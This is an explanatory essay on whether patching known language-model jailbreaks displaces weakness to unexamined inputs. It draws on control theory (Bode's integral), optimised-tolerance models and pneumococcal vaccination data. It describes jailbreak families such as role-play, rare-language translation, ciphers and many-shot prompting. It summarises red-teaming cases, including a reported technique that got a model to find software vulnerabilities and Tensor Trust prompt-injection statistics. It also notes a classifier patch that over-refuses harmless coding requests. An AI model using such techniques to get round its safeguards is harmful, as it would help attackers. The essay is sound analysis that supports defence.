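# Does Patching Known Jailbreaks Shift Fragility to Unexamined Inputs?

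## What would it mean for a patch to move a weakness instead of removing it?

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text and then writes text in answer to requests. Some of what it could write is dangerous, such as a recipe for a nerve agent or code for breaking into a hospital's computers. Developers therefore give their models safety training, which teaches them to refuse harmful requests through fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) or reinforcement learning (training that rewards preferred answers). A jailbreak is an input written to make the model produce what its safety training taught it to refuse. Early jailbreaks asked the model to play a character without rules. Later ones translated the request into Zulu, put it in the past tense, or hid it in a computer file format.

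A patch is any change a developer makes to stop a known jailbreak from working, whether to the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) or to a filter around the model. Developers usually patch a jailbreak once they learn of it, but somebody soon finds another. The forum post *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* describes years of this cycle, with new models jailbroken within days of release. One possible explanation is that patches never had much effect beyond the attacks they targeted. A more worrying one is that the patches themselves made the model more vulnerable to other attacks. The two explanations require different evidence, and people watching the cycle from outside can easily mistake one for the other.

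### Attacks and patches

*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreaks and defences, defines a jailbreak as a transformation of a harmful request P, which the model would refuse, into a rewritten request T(P). The attack succeeds if a human or automated judge finds that the model's answer to T(P) fulfils P. The judge compares the answer with P rather than T(P) because the rewriting may disguise what the attacker wants. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed.

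Jailbreaks that share a method form an attack family. Xu and colleagues distinguish seven families. In one, a program uses the model's output probabilities or internal gradients to search for effective strings of text. In another, a second language model writes and revises the prompts. Some families rely on persuasion and role-play devised by people, or on a conversation that escalates over many turns. Others exploit specific weaknesses, such as poor handling of rare languages and ciphers.

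The most direct patch is to fine-tune the model on refusals. The developer collects jailbreaks that worked, pairs each with the refusal it should have received, and trains the model on the pairs. In adversarial training, the developer repeatedly attacks the current model and trains it on those attacks paired with the correct behaviour. A third approach leaves the model unchanged and adds a classifier, a smaller AI system that reads the user's input or the model's output and blocks what looks harmful. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) lists measures that take fewer resources, such as adding safety reminders to the model's standing instructions and automatically paraphrasing the user's request before the model reads it.

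A case from June 2026 shows what a developer typically knows after patching. Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt Claude Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one instance, it also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic trained a new classifier to target this behaviour, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, a form of over-refusal (refusing harmless requests that resemble harmful ones). The 99% figure covers only the reported technique, so it doesn't measure how the change affected jailbreaks that nobody had reported.

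### Four possible outcomes

This table uses invented numbers for a model that faces three attack families. The developer knows about family A and patches against it.

| Invented attack success rates (%) | A (patched) | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the patch | 60 | 20 | 5 | 85 |
| After, with transfer | 2 | 8 | 3 | 13 |
| After, with residual fragility | 2 | 20 | 5 | 27 |
| After, with displaced fragility | 2 | 20 | 15 | 37 |
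| After, with conserved fragility | 2 | 50 | 33 | 85 |

Family A falls from 60% to 2% in every case, so a developer who tests only A gets the same good news each time.

Transfer means that a patch against one family of attacks also makes another less successful. It is plausible wherever several attacks exploit the same mechanism, and it can make patching much faster. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, group attacks into "patch regions", each of which a single repair can close. Suppose testers try one attack at random in each round, from N attacks that divide equally into m regions. Fixing attacks one at a time takes N × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N) rounds on average, while fixing whole regions takes m × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m). For 1,000 attacks in 10 regions, the averages are about 7,485 and 29 rounds.

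Residual fragility is weakness that existed before the patch and remains after it. Families B and C work exactly as well as they did before. *GuardrailAgent* describes this kind of weakness when it criticises filters for learning from limited data and then failing on new jailbreak techniques. The filters' protection did not extend far enough, but no input became more dangerous.

Fragility is displaced when a patch makes the model more vulnerable to some input. Here, the patch raises family C from 5% to 15%. The sum still drops from 85 to 37, so a patch can displace some weakness and be well worth having. Only some kinds of patch can displace weakness. Fine-tuning changes weights that the model uses for every input, so training it to refuse A may alter its response to C. A new filter that can only block, placed around an otherwise unchanged system, cannot raise the chance of a harmful answer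 to any input. Replacing an old filter with a retrained one can raise that chance, since the new filter may pass something that the old one caught.

Majumdar and Chavan's main theorem concerns a finite set of N attacks. They assume that in every round, testers have at least a probability ε of finding each unrepaired attack. They also assume that each reported attack receives an effective repair and that later updates preserve earlier protection, a condition they call retention. The probability that any attack remains after t rounds is then at most N(1 − ε)^t, which shrinks towards zero as t grows. Retention rules out displaced fragility by assumption. Majumdar and Chavan say explicitly that it needs its own justification, and they cite work in which further fine-tuning disrupted a model's safety training. Much of the disagreement about patching could be described as disagreement about how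 often retention holds.

Conserved fragility is a far stronger claim than displacement. It holds that total weakness, suitably measured, cannot fall, so any reduction in one place must be offset by an increase elsewhere. The last row shows such a case, where B and C together gain the 58 points that A lost. Even a hundred such cases would not establish that total weakness can never fall.

### Why the jailbreaks move even if the weakness does not

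In the residual row, the patch made no input less safe. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a month. Before the patch, they all use A because it works best, and they get 600 harmful answers. After the patch, A would get them only 20, so they switch to B and get 200. In a log of successful jailbreaks, B rises from zero to 200 a month. Anyone reading the log might well conclude that the patch had created a weakness at B, though B already worked 20% of the time before the patch.

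The pattern can continue indefinitely. Majumdar and Chavan imagine an endless list of attacks and a defence that covers the first t of them by round t. Every attack eventually stops working for good, but there is always a next one that still works, and each update changes which one that is.

Real attackers appear to respond closely to what works. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *What Victims Take Away*, analysed 563,349 attack records from Tensor Trust, an online game played in 2023 and 2024. Players wrote instructions for a language model that guarded a virtual bank account, and tried to get past other players' guards by prompt injection (text that leads a model to set aside its instructions). They could also read every attack on their own account. When an attack broke a player's defence, that player used it against someone else within a week 10.0% of the time. The figure was 0.03% for comparable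 attacks that were circulating at the time but had never reached the player. Players reused attacks that nearly worked little more often than those that plainly failed. They also repaired their defences, and after a repair, the success rate of attacks from the same family fell by 24.5 percentage points against that player, relative to other defenders. These attackers carried a method from one target to another, which is not quite the same as changing methods against a single model. But people this responsive to results seem unlikely to keep using a jailbreak after a patch has stopped it.

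*Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) reports a harsher example from ordinary software, an experiment in which one side repaired flaws in source code and the other tried to break in again. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender submitted a code change. In one of those rounds, a test confirmed that the original exploit no longer worked, but the attacker read the patch and found a way around it. The rounds came from continuing sessions, so they are not 117 independent trials. The paper's additional tests point to vulnerabilities that remained after the repair rather than ones the repair introduced.

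The cycle of patch and new jailbreak is therefore weak evidence for displacement, since we would expect the same cycle if patches left some weaknesses in place and attackers kept looking for them. The forum post on inner misalignment instead concludes from the cycle that models learn narrow stand-ins for the rule against helping people do harm. If so, patches transfer poorly to other inputs, but that could happen without making any input less safe. One commenter objected that the existence of harmful inputs does not show that defence is infeasible, because what matters is how hard they are to find. This raises the question of what a measure of total weakness should add up.

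### Why "total fragility" needs a weighting

The sum in the table treats the three families as equally important, without justification. Family C might yield weapons instructions while family A yields rude jokes. A more general total multiplies each family's success rate by a weight before adding them.

With the same model and measurements, the total for the displaced row can fall, rise or stay the same depending on the weight given to C. If A and B each have a weight of 1 and C has a weight of w, the total is 80 + 5w before the patch and 22 + 15w after it. The total falls from 85 to 37 when w = 1 and rises from 130 to 172 when w = 10. When w = 5.8, it is 109 both before and after, which would look like perfect conservation.

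The conserved row is just as sensitive to weighting. If the weights follow what attackers were doing before the patch, say 90% of attempts with A and 5% each with B and C, the average success rate drops from about 55% to 6%. That overstates the patch's benefit, since attackers will not keep using A. Dividing attacks into families is also a form of weighting. If someone splits B into two families with the same success rates, the supposedly constant sum goes from 105 to 135. Counting individual inputs would avoid this division but would give most of the weight to meaningless strings that nobody is likely to type.

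Transfer does not have this problem, because if every success rate falls, the total falls under any positive weights. But when some rates fall and others rise, there are always weights that make the changes cancel. Anyone who claims that fragility is conserved therefore has to choose the weights beforehand and justify them. Bode's integral, a theorem about feedback controllers, fixes its measure in advance, but there is no agreed equivalent for language models.

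Published ratings weight things differently. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak a model reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Two of the four models tested broke for under $300 each. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single attempt will break a model, with separate figures for chemical and biological misuse. A patch that stopped many cheap attacks but left one expensive attack fully reliable could score very well on the first measure, but a tester who used the expensive attack would see no change on the second. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes an index that balances refusals of harmful requests against answers to harmless ones, so over-refusal like that seen after the Fable 5 patch would count against a model.

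Severity scales make the weights explicit. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* formula bases 40% of a jailbreak's score on the share of vendors and models it affects, and the remaining 60% on how flexible it is across subjects and how dangerous its outputs are. A draft scale from Anthropic starts from how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. In one of its worked examples, attackers jailbreak a model into finding Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have rated as serious then, but it scores zero today because every scanner detects the flaw, even though the model's behaviour is the same. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed its own common rating system in November 2026. A common standard would make totals comparable, but it would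 not establish that its weights are the correct ones.

### What evidence separates the outcomes

The basic test is to run the same inputs on the model before and after the patch, several times each because the model's answers vary between runs. The inputs have to include attack families that the patch did not target. If attacks from those families succeed less often after the patch, its protection has transferred to them. If they succeed about as often, the weakness is residual. If they succeed more often, the patch has displaced some of the weakness to them.

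A fixed set of inputs contains only known attacks, however, and the worry is about inputs that nobody has examined. So testers also need to try jailbreaks found after the patch on the old version. If a jailbreak works there too, the weakness existed before the patch. If it fails, the patch may have created the weakness, but the attack's wording could also explain the failure. Attackers try many phrasings until one works, and a commenter on the forum post observes that a carefully tuned jailbreak loses much of its effect when paraphrased. An attack tuned against the new version might therefore fail on the old one just because it wasn't tuned for it. A fair comparison requires attackers to put the same effort into both versions.

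The two versions should also differ only in the patch. New releases often include other changes, and Majumdar and Chavan point out that longer inputs make new attacks possible. Many-shot jailbreaking, for example, fills a long prompt with examples of a model complying with harmful requests. If it works on a patched release that also accepts longer prompts, the cause may be the longer prompts rather than the patch.

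The claim that fragility is conserved is harder to test than the rest. Even if a patch lowered the success rate of every attack in a large and varied set, fragility could have increased on inputs outside the set, and no finite amount of testing would rule that out. The claim needs a proof with a stated measure and assumptions, and an argument that real language models satisfy those assumptions.

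## What does control theory prove about conserved fragility?

In 1945, the engineer Hendrik Bode showed that when a system that corrects its own errors, such as a thermostat or an autopilot, becomes less sensitive to some disturbances, it usually has to become more sensitive to others. His theorem has a precise measure of fragility and explicit assumptions, so we can check which of these have counterparts in a language model.

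### Feedback and sensitivity

Cruise control works by feedback. A controller measures the car's speed, compares it with the speed the driver chose, and adjusts the throttle to reduce the difference. Hills disturb the speed, and engineers describe a disturbance by its frequency, which is how quickly it rises and falls. Long, gentle hills have a low frequency, and short, steep ones have a higher frequency. The usual unit is radians per second (rad/s), and one cycle per second is about 6.28 rad/s.

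The loop gain L measures how strongly the system corrects an error: if the remaining error is e, the correction is L × e. The remaining error is the disturbance d minus the correction, so e = d/(1 + L). The factor S = 1/(1 + L) is called the sensitivity function. If L is 9 for long hills, S is 0.1, and a hill that would have slowed the car by 10 km/h slows it by 1 km/h.

Corrections take time, however. If the hills come quickly, the throttle may open just as the car starts downhill, and the correction then adds to the error. In the simplest case, L is negative. If L = −0.5, for example, S is 2 and the controller doubles the disturbance. In general, L is a complex number that represents both the strength and the timing of the correction, and the amplification is the size of S, written |S|. *Feedback Fundamentals* (Åström, 2020) lists two drawbacks of feedback: it can make a system unstable,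 and it lets in measurement noise.

### Bode's integral

Bode's theorem adds up the natural logarithm of |S| over all frequencies ω. For a stable loop that responds weakly enough to high frequencies,

∫₀^∞ ln|S(jω)| dω = 0

where j is the square root of −1. The logarithm is negative at frequencies where the controller reduces disturbances and positive where it amplifies them, so the two areas must be equal. Engineers call this the waterbed effect, because pushing down one part of a waterbed raises another.

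Conservation fixes the total amplification, but its peak depends on the available bandwidth. Suppose a controller cuts |S| to 0.1 over a band 1 rad/s wide. The reduction in ln |S| has an area of ln 10, about 2.30, which amplification at other frequencies must match. Spread evenly over the next 9 rad/s, that amplification raises |S| to about 1.29. Over only 1 rad/s, it raises |S| to 10. Over 1,000 rad/s, the increase is about 0.2%, which is barely noticeable.

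Digital controllers have limited bandwidth because they act in discrete time steps, and no signal can have a frequency above π radians per step. *A Nonlinear Version of Bode's Sensitivity Integral* (Iglesias and Zang, 2002) derives a lower bound on the peak of |S| for this case. A controller that cuts |S| to 0.1 over a tenth of the frequency range must have a peak of at least 1.29. The minimum peak rises to 10 for half the range and to a billion for nine tenths.

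*Reverse Engineering of Biological Complexity* (Csete and Doyle, 2002) shows the trade-off with a small simulated controller. Its equations give the following values as the gain increases.

| Gain | Sensitivity to a slow disturbance (frequency 0.01) | Highest sensitivity at any frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 1.07 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.47 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 3.35 |

With the highest gain, the system almost ignores slow disturbances, but it overshoots and oscillates when something disturbs it suddenly.

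Feedback can still be useful when the integral is zero, because the integral weights all frequencies equally and an engineer has no reason to. Suppose the disturbances in the first 1 rad/s carry a hundred times as much power per rad/s as those in the next 9. A controller that cuts |S| to 0.1 in the first band and raises it to 1.29 in the second then reduces the total power of the error by about 85%. Csete and Doyle advise designers to put the amplification where the uncertainties are relatively small.

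### What the theorem assumes

The loop must be linear, meaning that doubling a disturbance doubles its effect, and its behaviour must not change over time. L is a ratio of two polynomials. Its zeros are the values where the numerator is zero, and its poles are the values where the denominator is zero. L needs at least two more poles than zeros, which makes the loop's response die away quickly at high frequencies. It must have no unstable poles, which correspond to motions that grow by themselves. Finally, the system must be stable with the controller switched on.

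If L has only one more pole than zeros, the integral can be negative. Chen, in *2 principles of feedback design*, gives its value as −πk/2, where k is the limit of s × L(s) as s grows. For example, if L = k/(s + a), with k and a both positive, |S| is below 1 at every frequency, so the controller reduces every disturbance. Emami-Naeini and de Roover (2019), in *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints*, relate the integral to how much feedback speeds up the system's response, which in this example is exactly k. The example shows that feedback alone does not imply conservation, although engineers rarely get this advantage in practice because real sensors and motors add their own lags.

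Unstable poles make the integral positive. *Architecture, constraints, and behavior* (Doyle and Csete, 2011) considers a person balancing a stick upright on one hand. Left alone, the stick falls at a rate p that increases as the stick gets shorter. The integral must be at least πp, whereas the minimum is zero if the stick hangs down. For a small weight on top of a very light stick, p is about 3.1 per second at a length of 1 metre and 9.9 at 10 centimetres, so the minimum net amplification is about three times as large for the shorter stick. Near the shortest length that people can balance, their hands start to oscillate.

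### Why nonlinear and learned controllers face a similar limit

Iglesias and Zang attribute Bode's result to causality (a controller cannot use information it doesn't have yet) rather than linearity. The theorem may therefore still be relevant to neural networks, even though they are not linear.

Suppose a new disturbance arrives at every time step, and the controller adds a correction based on earlier measurements. Someone who knew all the earlier disturbances and the system's starting state could work out the correction in advance. Adding it therefore shifts the possible values of the error up or down without narrowing their spread. Given the past, the next error is exactly as uncertain as the next disturbance. This holds whether the controller calculates its correction with a simple formula or a large neural network.

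Information theorists measure this kind of uncertainty by the entropy rate, the average uncertainty about the next value given all the previous ones. In a linear loop, the change in entropy rate from disturbance to error equals the average of ln|S| over frequency. If the entropy rate doesn't change, that average is zero, which is Bode's result. Iglesias and Zang prove that the entropy rate stays the same in a class of nonlinear systems. Their proof requires that the system be stable with and without feedback, and that the influence of old inputs fade. They call their results for other nonlinear systems tentative.

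Later papers relaxed different assumptions. Martins and Dahleh's *Fundamental Limitations of Performance in the Presence of Finite Capacity Feedback* (2005) keeps the controlled system linear but allows any causal controller that meets some technical conditions on its memory. It also derives a second limit, set by how much information reaches the controller. For a stable system, cutting |S| to 0.1 over a tenth of the frequency range takes at least 0.33 bits per time step, however the controller uses them. They conclude in *Feedback Control in the Presence of Noisy Channels* (2008) that causal feedback can move the randomness that disturbances introduce to other times or frequencies but cannot reduce it. *Stationary and Ergodic Properties of Stochastic Non-Linear Systems Controlled over Communication Channels* (2015) generalises Bode's formula to certain nonlinear systems with random disturbances,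 and *Three laws of feedback systems* (2014) derives related limits for causal systems with causal controllers.

Even when the entropy rate is conserved, the quantity that people care about, such as the typical size of the error, can fall a long way. Suppose each disturbance equals 0.9 times the previous one plus fresh noise, and that the disturbances have a standard deviation of 1. The fresh noise then has a standard deviation of about 0.44. *Fundamental Limits of Controlled Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (Fang and Zhu, 2020) proves a lower bound on the error that any causal, stabilising controller can achieve, explicitly including controllers that use deep learning. For normally distributed noise and a stable linear system, the bound here is 0.44. A controller that predicts and removes the rest of the disturbance would therefore cut the typical error by more than half without changing the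 entropy rate.

### Doyle's "conservation of fragility"

John Doyle, a control theorist at the California Institute of Technology, has done the most to carry Bode's result beyond engineering. Csete and Doyle define fragility as log|S| and call the fact that its integral is zero a law of "conservation of fragility", so the law restates Bode's theorem. They add in a note that the integral can exceed zero in relatively rare circumstances, which makes the law a lower limit on fragility rather than a conservation law.

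Csete and Doyle also apply the idea to biology, where their evidence consists of examples of real trade-offs. The human immune system protects against parasites, but it can also attack the body's own organs. Similarly, gluing Lego bricks together makes a toy harder to break but its parts harder to reuse. Nobody has found a common unit for showing that the toy's gain in strength equals its loss in reusability. Csete and Doyle write only that such trade-offs "presumably" constrain evolution. Zimmer (2007), in a profile for *Discover* magazine, reports a broader version of Doyle's view, that tuning any system to be robust under one set of conditions makes it fragile under others.

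Doyle and Csete are more cautious in their 2011 paper. They write that some versions of these trade-offs have precise mathematical forms, but they call the claim that complex systems need layered designs to balance them "more speculative". Doyle's work on highly optimized tolerance, a theory of systems designed around expected shocks, uses a different kind of model and doesn't depend on Bode's integral.

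### Comparing the theorem with a language model

To apply Bode's result to jailbreaks, we would need something to play the part of each of its terms. These are the nearest candidates.

| Control theory | Language model | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbance | A jailbreak | Attackers choose it to suit the system |
| Frequency | An attack family | Families overlap and have no natural width |
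| Sensitivity | Success rate after a patch, divided by the rate before | Success rates cannot exceed 100% |
| Feedback loop | The cycle of finding and patching jailbreaks | A refusal is not a correction added to a signal |
| Loop gain | Strength of training against each family | No formula connects it to the success rate |
| Poles and zeros | None | The theorem's conditions have no meaning |

It is hard to find a counterpart to frequency in jailbreaking. A linear loop treats each frequency separately, so a slow disturbance produces only a slow error. Attack families aren't separate in this way, since an attacker can translate a role-play prompt into Zulu. Frequency has a literal meaning for image classifiers, because pictures contain coarse and fine patterns, but a classifier still isn't a linear feedback loop.

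Sensitivity is also hard to translate into attack success rates. In the earlier table's invented case of conserved fragility, the success rates of the three attack families summed to 85 both before and after the patch, but the logarithms of their after-to-before ratios add up to about −0.60, so by Bode's measure total fragility fell. Success rates also can't exceed 100%, whereas Bode's |S| has no upper limit. Suppose a better patch cut family A from 60% to 0.1%, a 600-fold reduction. Even if B and C rose from 20% and 5% to 100%, their combined increase would be only 100-fold (5 × 20), so with equal weights on these three families, the logarithms could not add up to zero.

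A language model has a kind of feedback loop, because it writes one piece of text at a time and reads what it has written so far. But it reads the user's whole message before it starts to answer, like a cruise controller with a map of every hill ahead. A controller with full advance notice of a disturbance can cancel it, so the causality argument doesn't apply to a model answering a single message.

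The entropy argument fits the patching cycle better, since developers train on past jailbreaks without knowing the next one. But it relies on the controller adding its correction to the disturbance, so that different disturbances still produce different results. A refusal can turn a thousand different jailbreaks into the same harmless answer, which destroys uncertainty instead of moving it. A filter that can only block is therefore a counterexample to any law that jailbreak success must rise somewhere whenever it falls elsewhere. Such a filter may well refuse more harmless requests, but a conservation law would then need a fixed ratio of blocked attacks to blocked harmless requests, and Bode's theorem doesn't supply one.

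No published theorem like Bode's appears to cover the weaknesses of classifiers or language models. Fang and Zhu come closest, because their bounds cover learned controllers. If a language model steered a machine that met their assumptions, the bounds would apply to its steering errors, but not to how often it would help someone make a weapon. The University of Iowa (2026) describes a mathematical result that attributes the fragility of trained neural networks to feature compression, meaning that a network effectively relies on a small subset of the meaningful features in its input. That could explain why small changes fool a network, but it doesn't imply that making the network less fragile to one change makes it more fragile to another. A network that used more features might simply be more robust.

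The linear theory is still relevant. Recht (2026) argues in *Structured Uncertainties* that if a robustness problem appears in simple linear systems, we shouldn't just hope that it is absent from harder nonlinear ones. In one of Recht's examples, a system with several connected control loops tolerates errors up to a size of about 2 if the same error affects every loop, but only about 0.004 if errors can mix the loops. An engineer who tested only the first kind of error would overestimate the system's tolerance by a factor of about 500. Because the weakness was there before any testing, the example supports testing combinations of attacks more than it supports the claim that patches create new weaknesses.

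## Do systems optimised against expected shocks become more fragile to others?

In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, Doyle and the physicist Jean Carlson argue that when designers or natural selection fit a system closely to the shocks it usually meets, it becomes robust yet fragile, resisting those shocks but unusually sensitive to others. Their theory seems relevant to patching because developers who train a model against known jailbreaks are also fitting it to the shocks they expect. It predicts that protection against one shock can come at the expense of another, but only if the designer is dividing a limited resource that is already in full use.

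### A forest planned around its sparks

Carlson and Doyle model a forest as a 32 by 32 grid in which each site either holds a tree or is empty. A single spark lands on one site. If that site holds a tree, the fire spreads from neighbour to neighbour until the whole connected cluster has burnt; otherwise, nothing burns. The yield is the average share of the grid that still holds living trees afterwards.

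Suppose first that someone plants the trees at random. While the forest is sparse, clusters are small and extra trees raise the yield. At a critical density, about 59% on a large square grid, clusters merge into one that spans the forest, and the yield falls beyond roughly this point. At a density of 90%, nearly every tree belongs to the same cluster, so a spark has a 90% chance of burning about 90% of the grid. This leaves an average yield of about 9%.

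A planner who knows where sparks tend to land can do far better. One of Carlson and Doyle's methods starts with an empty grid and adds one tree at a time, always at the site that gives the highest expected yield. In their example, most sparks land near one corner, and the method achieves yields above 90%. It leaves lines of empty sites as firebreaks, close together near that corner and far apart elsewhere, so the forest has small patches of trees where sparks are common and large ones where they are rare.

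This layout has two weaknesses that a random forest lacks. If sparks start to land evenly across the grid, they hit each stand in proportion to its area, so large fires become more likely than small ones. And if a tree grows in a firebreak, fire can cross into the next stand. In a random forest, one extra tree hardly matters on average, and neither does where the sparks land.

However, a random forest is insensitive partly because it burns badly whatever happens. A smaller, invented example separates sensitivity from loss. Seven firebreaks divide a long strip of forest into eight patches, with one firebreak in the middle. The planner expects 90% of sparks to land in the left half, so the best layout for that forecast has six patches on the left and two on the right.

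| Average share of the forest burnt (%) | 90% of sparks on the left | Sparks spread evenly | 90% of sparks on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No firebreaks | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Four patches in each half | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Six on the left, two on the right | 10.0 | 16.7 | 23.3 |

The optimised layout does worse than the even one if the forecast is wrong, but it does much better than having no firebreaks under every pattern of sparks. Carlson and Doyle's theory is mainly about choosing between ways of arranging protection, but a developer who asks whether a patch did harm is comparing the model with its earlier version, which may have had little protection anywhere.

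### Dividing a fixed budget

*Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes* (Manning, Carlson and Doyle) analyses a version of the theory without a map. A designer faces several kinds of shock with known probabilities and allocates some resource to each, up to a fixed total. In the simplest case, the loss from a shock is 1 divided by the resource allocated to it, ignoring a constant.

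Take three shocks with probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and a total resource of 3. A shock causes a loss of 1/r, where r is the resource allocated to it, so allocating 1 to each gives an expected loss of 1. A shock with probability p contributes p/r to the expected loss, and adding a small amount δ to r reduces this by about δ × p/r². The designer can therefore reduce the expected loss by moving resource from a shock with a smaller p/r² to one with a larger p/r². The expected loss is lowest when p/r² is the same for all three, which means allocating resource in proportion to the square root of probability. The square roots are about 0.95, 0.30 and 0.10, and scaling them to add up to 3 gives the amounts below.

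| Shock | Probability | Loss with equal spending | Optimal spending | Loss with optimal spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.90 | 1 | 2.11 | 0.47 |
| Occasional | 0.09 | 1 | 0.67 | 1.50 |
| Rare | 0.01 | 1 | 0.22 | 4.50 |
| Expected loss | | 1 | | 0.61 |

The expected loss falls by 39%, but the rare shock now costs about 4.5 instead of 1.

That trade-off is worthwhile if the probabilities are roughly right. If the probabilities of the other two shocks stay in a ratio of ten to one, the rare shock's probability would have to rise from 1% to about 11% before equal spending did better.

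The trade-off is much worse if an opponent chooses the shock, as jailbreakers do. The opponent would pick the rare shock every time, causing damage of 4.5, whereas dividing the 3 units equally limits the damage to 1. Any other division leaves some shock with less than 1 unit, which raises the maximum damage.

### Why the harm depends on the budget

In this example, the loss from the rare shock grew because the designer took 0.78 units away from it, not because protection against the common shock increased. If the designer instead obtained 1.11 new units, used them all against the common shock, and left the other two allocations unchanged, the losses would be 0.47, 1 and 1, and the expected loss would be 0.53. The remaining weakness would be residual, and no shock would cause a larger loss than before.

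A larger budget does not prevent harm if the designer also reallocates the existing units. With the same 4.11 units, the division that minimises expected loss gives the rare shock only 0.30, so that shock causes a loss of about 3.3. The total would have to reach about 13.5 units before this method gave the rare shock a full unit again. A patch can therefore avoid harm by adding resources if it also leaves existing protection in place, a condition Majumdar and Chavan call retention.

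Manning and colleagues also describe a version in which the resource has a price but no cap. The designer buys protection against each shock until another unit would cost more than it saves, so the amount bought for one shock depends only on the price and on how often that shock occurs. Suppose the three probabilities are yearly rates and the occasional shock becomes as frequent as the common one. Under a cap of 3, the best response takes more resource from the rare shock, and the loss from that shock rises from 4.5 to 6.7. At a fixed price, the designer buys more protection against the occasional shock and keeps the same protection against the other two. Manning and colleagues find that the form of the limit matters little for the distribution of failure sizes, but it matters a great deal for whether one repair weakens another defence.

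Even a fixed budget forces a trade-off only once the designer is using it efficiently. Kitano (2010), in *Violations of robustness trade-offs*, argues that robustness in biology may be conserved only in a sufficiently optimised system, not in one whose design can still be improved. Engineers call the limit of such optimisation a Pareto front, which *Fundamental Trade-Offs in the Robustness of Biological Systems with Feedback Regulation* defines as the set of solutions in which no objective can improve without at least one other getting worse.

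A careless designer with 3 units might spend 0.8 on each of three shocks and waste the remaining 0.6. Spending that 0.6 on the common shock reduces the loss it causes from 1.25 to 0.71, while the loss from each of the other two stays at 1.25. The designer has to accept a larger loss from one shock to reduce the loss from another only when no units are being wasted.

Carlson and Doyle's later work seems to make fragility harder to avoid. *Complexity and robustness* (2002) presents robust yet fragile behaviour as inevitable in complex systems, not an accident of evolution or engineering. *Highly Optimized Tolerance* (2000), a follow-up on the role of design, reports that even a little design produces the characteristic states in the forest model. This is compatible with Kitano's argument. A roughly planned forest already has a layout fitted to where sparks usually land, so a change in that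 pattern can hurt it. It may also have badly placed firebreaks that the planner could move without making anything worse. A system can therefore be sensitive to unexpected shocks long before further improvements require a trade-off.

Evidence from yeast is mixed. *Performance and robustness analysis reveals phenotypic trade-offs in yeast* found that robustness tended to be lower where ethanol yield, biomass yield or cell dry weight was higher. But growth rate and its robustness rose together, which counts against a universal trade-off. This also suggests that yeasts with low scores on both had room to improve, as Kitano would expect. The study's own explanation is that evolution has already optimised growth rate, while a lack of optimisation may account for the trade-offs in the other traits, which is almost the reverse of Kitano's explanation. We can't tell from correlations alone which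 explanation is right.

### How much a cautious design costs

Minimising expected loss treats one loss of 100 as no worse than a hundred losses of 1. In *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002) asked what happens to the forest if the planner especially dislikes large fires. If s is the share of the forest that burns, their planner values the outcome at (1 − s)^α/α. When α is 1, every tree counts equally. Lower values give more weight to large fires, and when α is below zero, losing the whole forest counts as infinitely bad.

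On a grid of 128 by 128 sites, the average yield fell from 90.4% at the ordinary optimum to 90.0% with α at −3 and 88.8% with α at −5, but the cautious planner eliminated fires that destroyed everything. Newman and colleagues describe the reduction as a few per cent of the yield at most. However, the combined loss to fires and firebreaks rose by about a sixth, from 9.6% of the grid at the ordinary optimum to 11.2% with α at −5.

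They also conjecture that caution would reduce the effects of design flaws and changes in the sparks, because it makes the largest patches smaller. They did not test this, and note that caution could have greater drawbacks in other models, including the resource model.

In the three-shock example, reducing the fragility raises the expected loss only slightly. A designer who minimises the average *square* of the loss should spend in proportion to the cube root of probability, which gives about 1.78, 0.83 and 0.40 units. The expected loss is then 0.64, or 6% above the minimum, while the loss from the rare shock falls from 4.5 to 2.5. That is still more than the loss under equal spending, so a mild dislike of large losses reduces the fragility without removing it.

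### What happened after pneumococcal vaccination

One way to test the theory is to look at the sizes of real failures, because its models predict a power law, in which events become rarer by a fixed factor each time their size grows by a given factor. Newman and colleagues' two-dimensional forest model predicts that fires at least 100 times larger should be about a thousandth as common, but measurements they cite from real forests imply about a tenth. Manning and colleagues' resource model predicts a tenth, and they report good agreement with wildfires. But random forests at the critical density also produce power laws, and Carlson and Doyle call these the least consequential feature of their theory. Fire sizes cannot show whether preventing one kind of failure caused another, which requires measurements from before and after an intervention, such as those available for vaccination.

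Pneumococcus is a bacterium that lives in many young children's noses and throats, usually without causing illness, but it sometimes invades the blood or the lining of the brain. It has more than 100 serotypes, which differ in their outer capsules. Much like a patch against the best-known threats, the first widely used pneumococcal vaccine for infants, PCV7, covered seven of the serotypes that most often caused serious disease.

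*Serotype-Specific Changes in Invasive Pneumococcal Disease after Pneumococcal Conjugate Vaccine Introduction* (Feikin, Kagucia and colleagues, 2013) pooled surveillance data from 21 sites, mostly in Europe and North America. It used each site's data from before vaccination to estimate the rate of invasive disease expected without the vaccine. This table gives the observed rate divided by the expected rate seven years after the vaccine's introduction, when five sites still had data.

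| Age group | Vaccine serotypes | Other serotypes | All serotypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 | 0.03 | 2.81 | 0.49 |
| 18–49 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| 50–64 | 0.15 | 1.72 | 0.84 |
| 65 and over | 0.12 | 1.45 | 0.74 |

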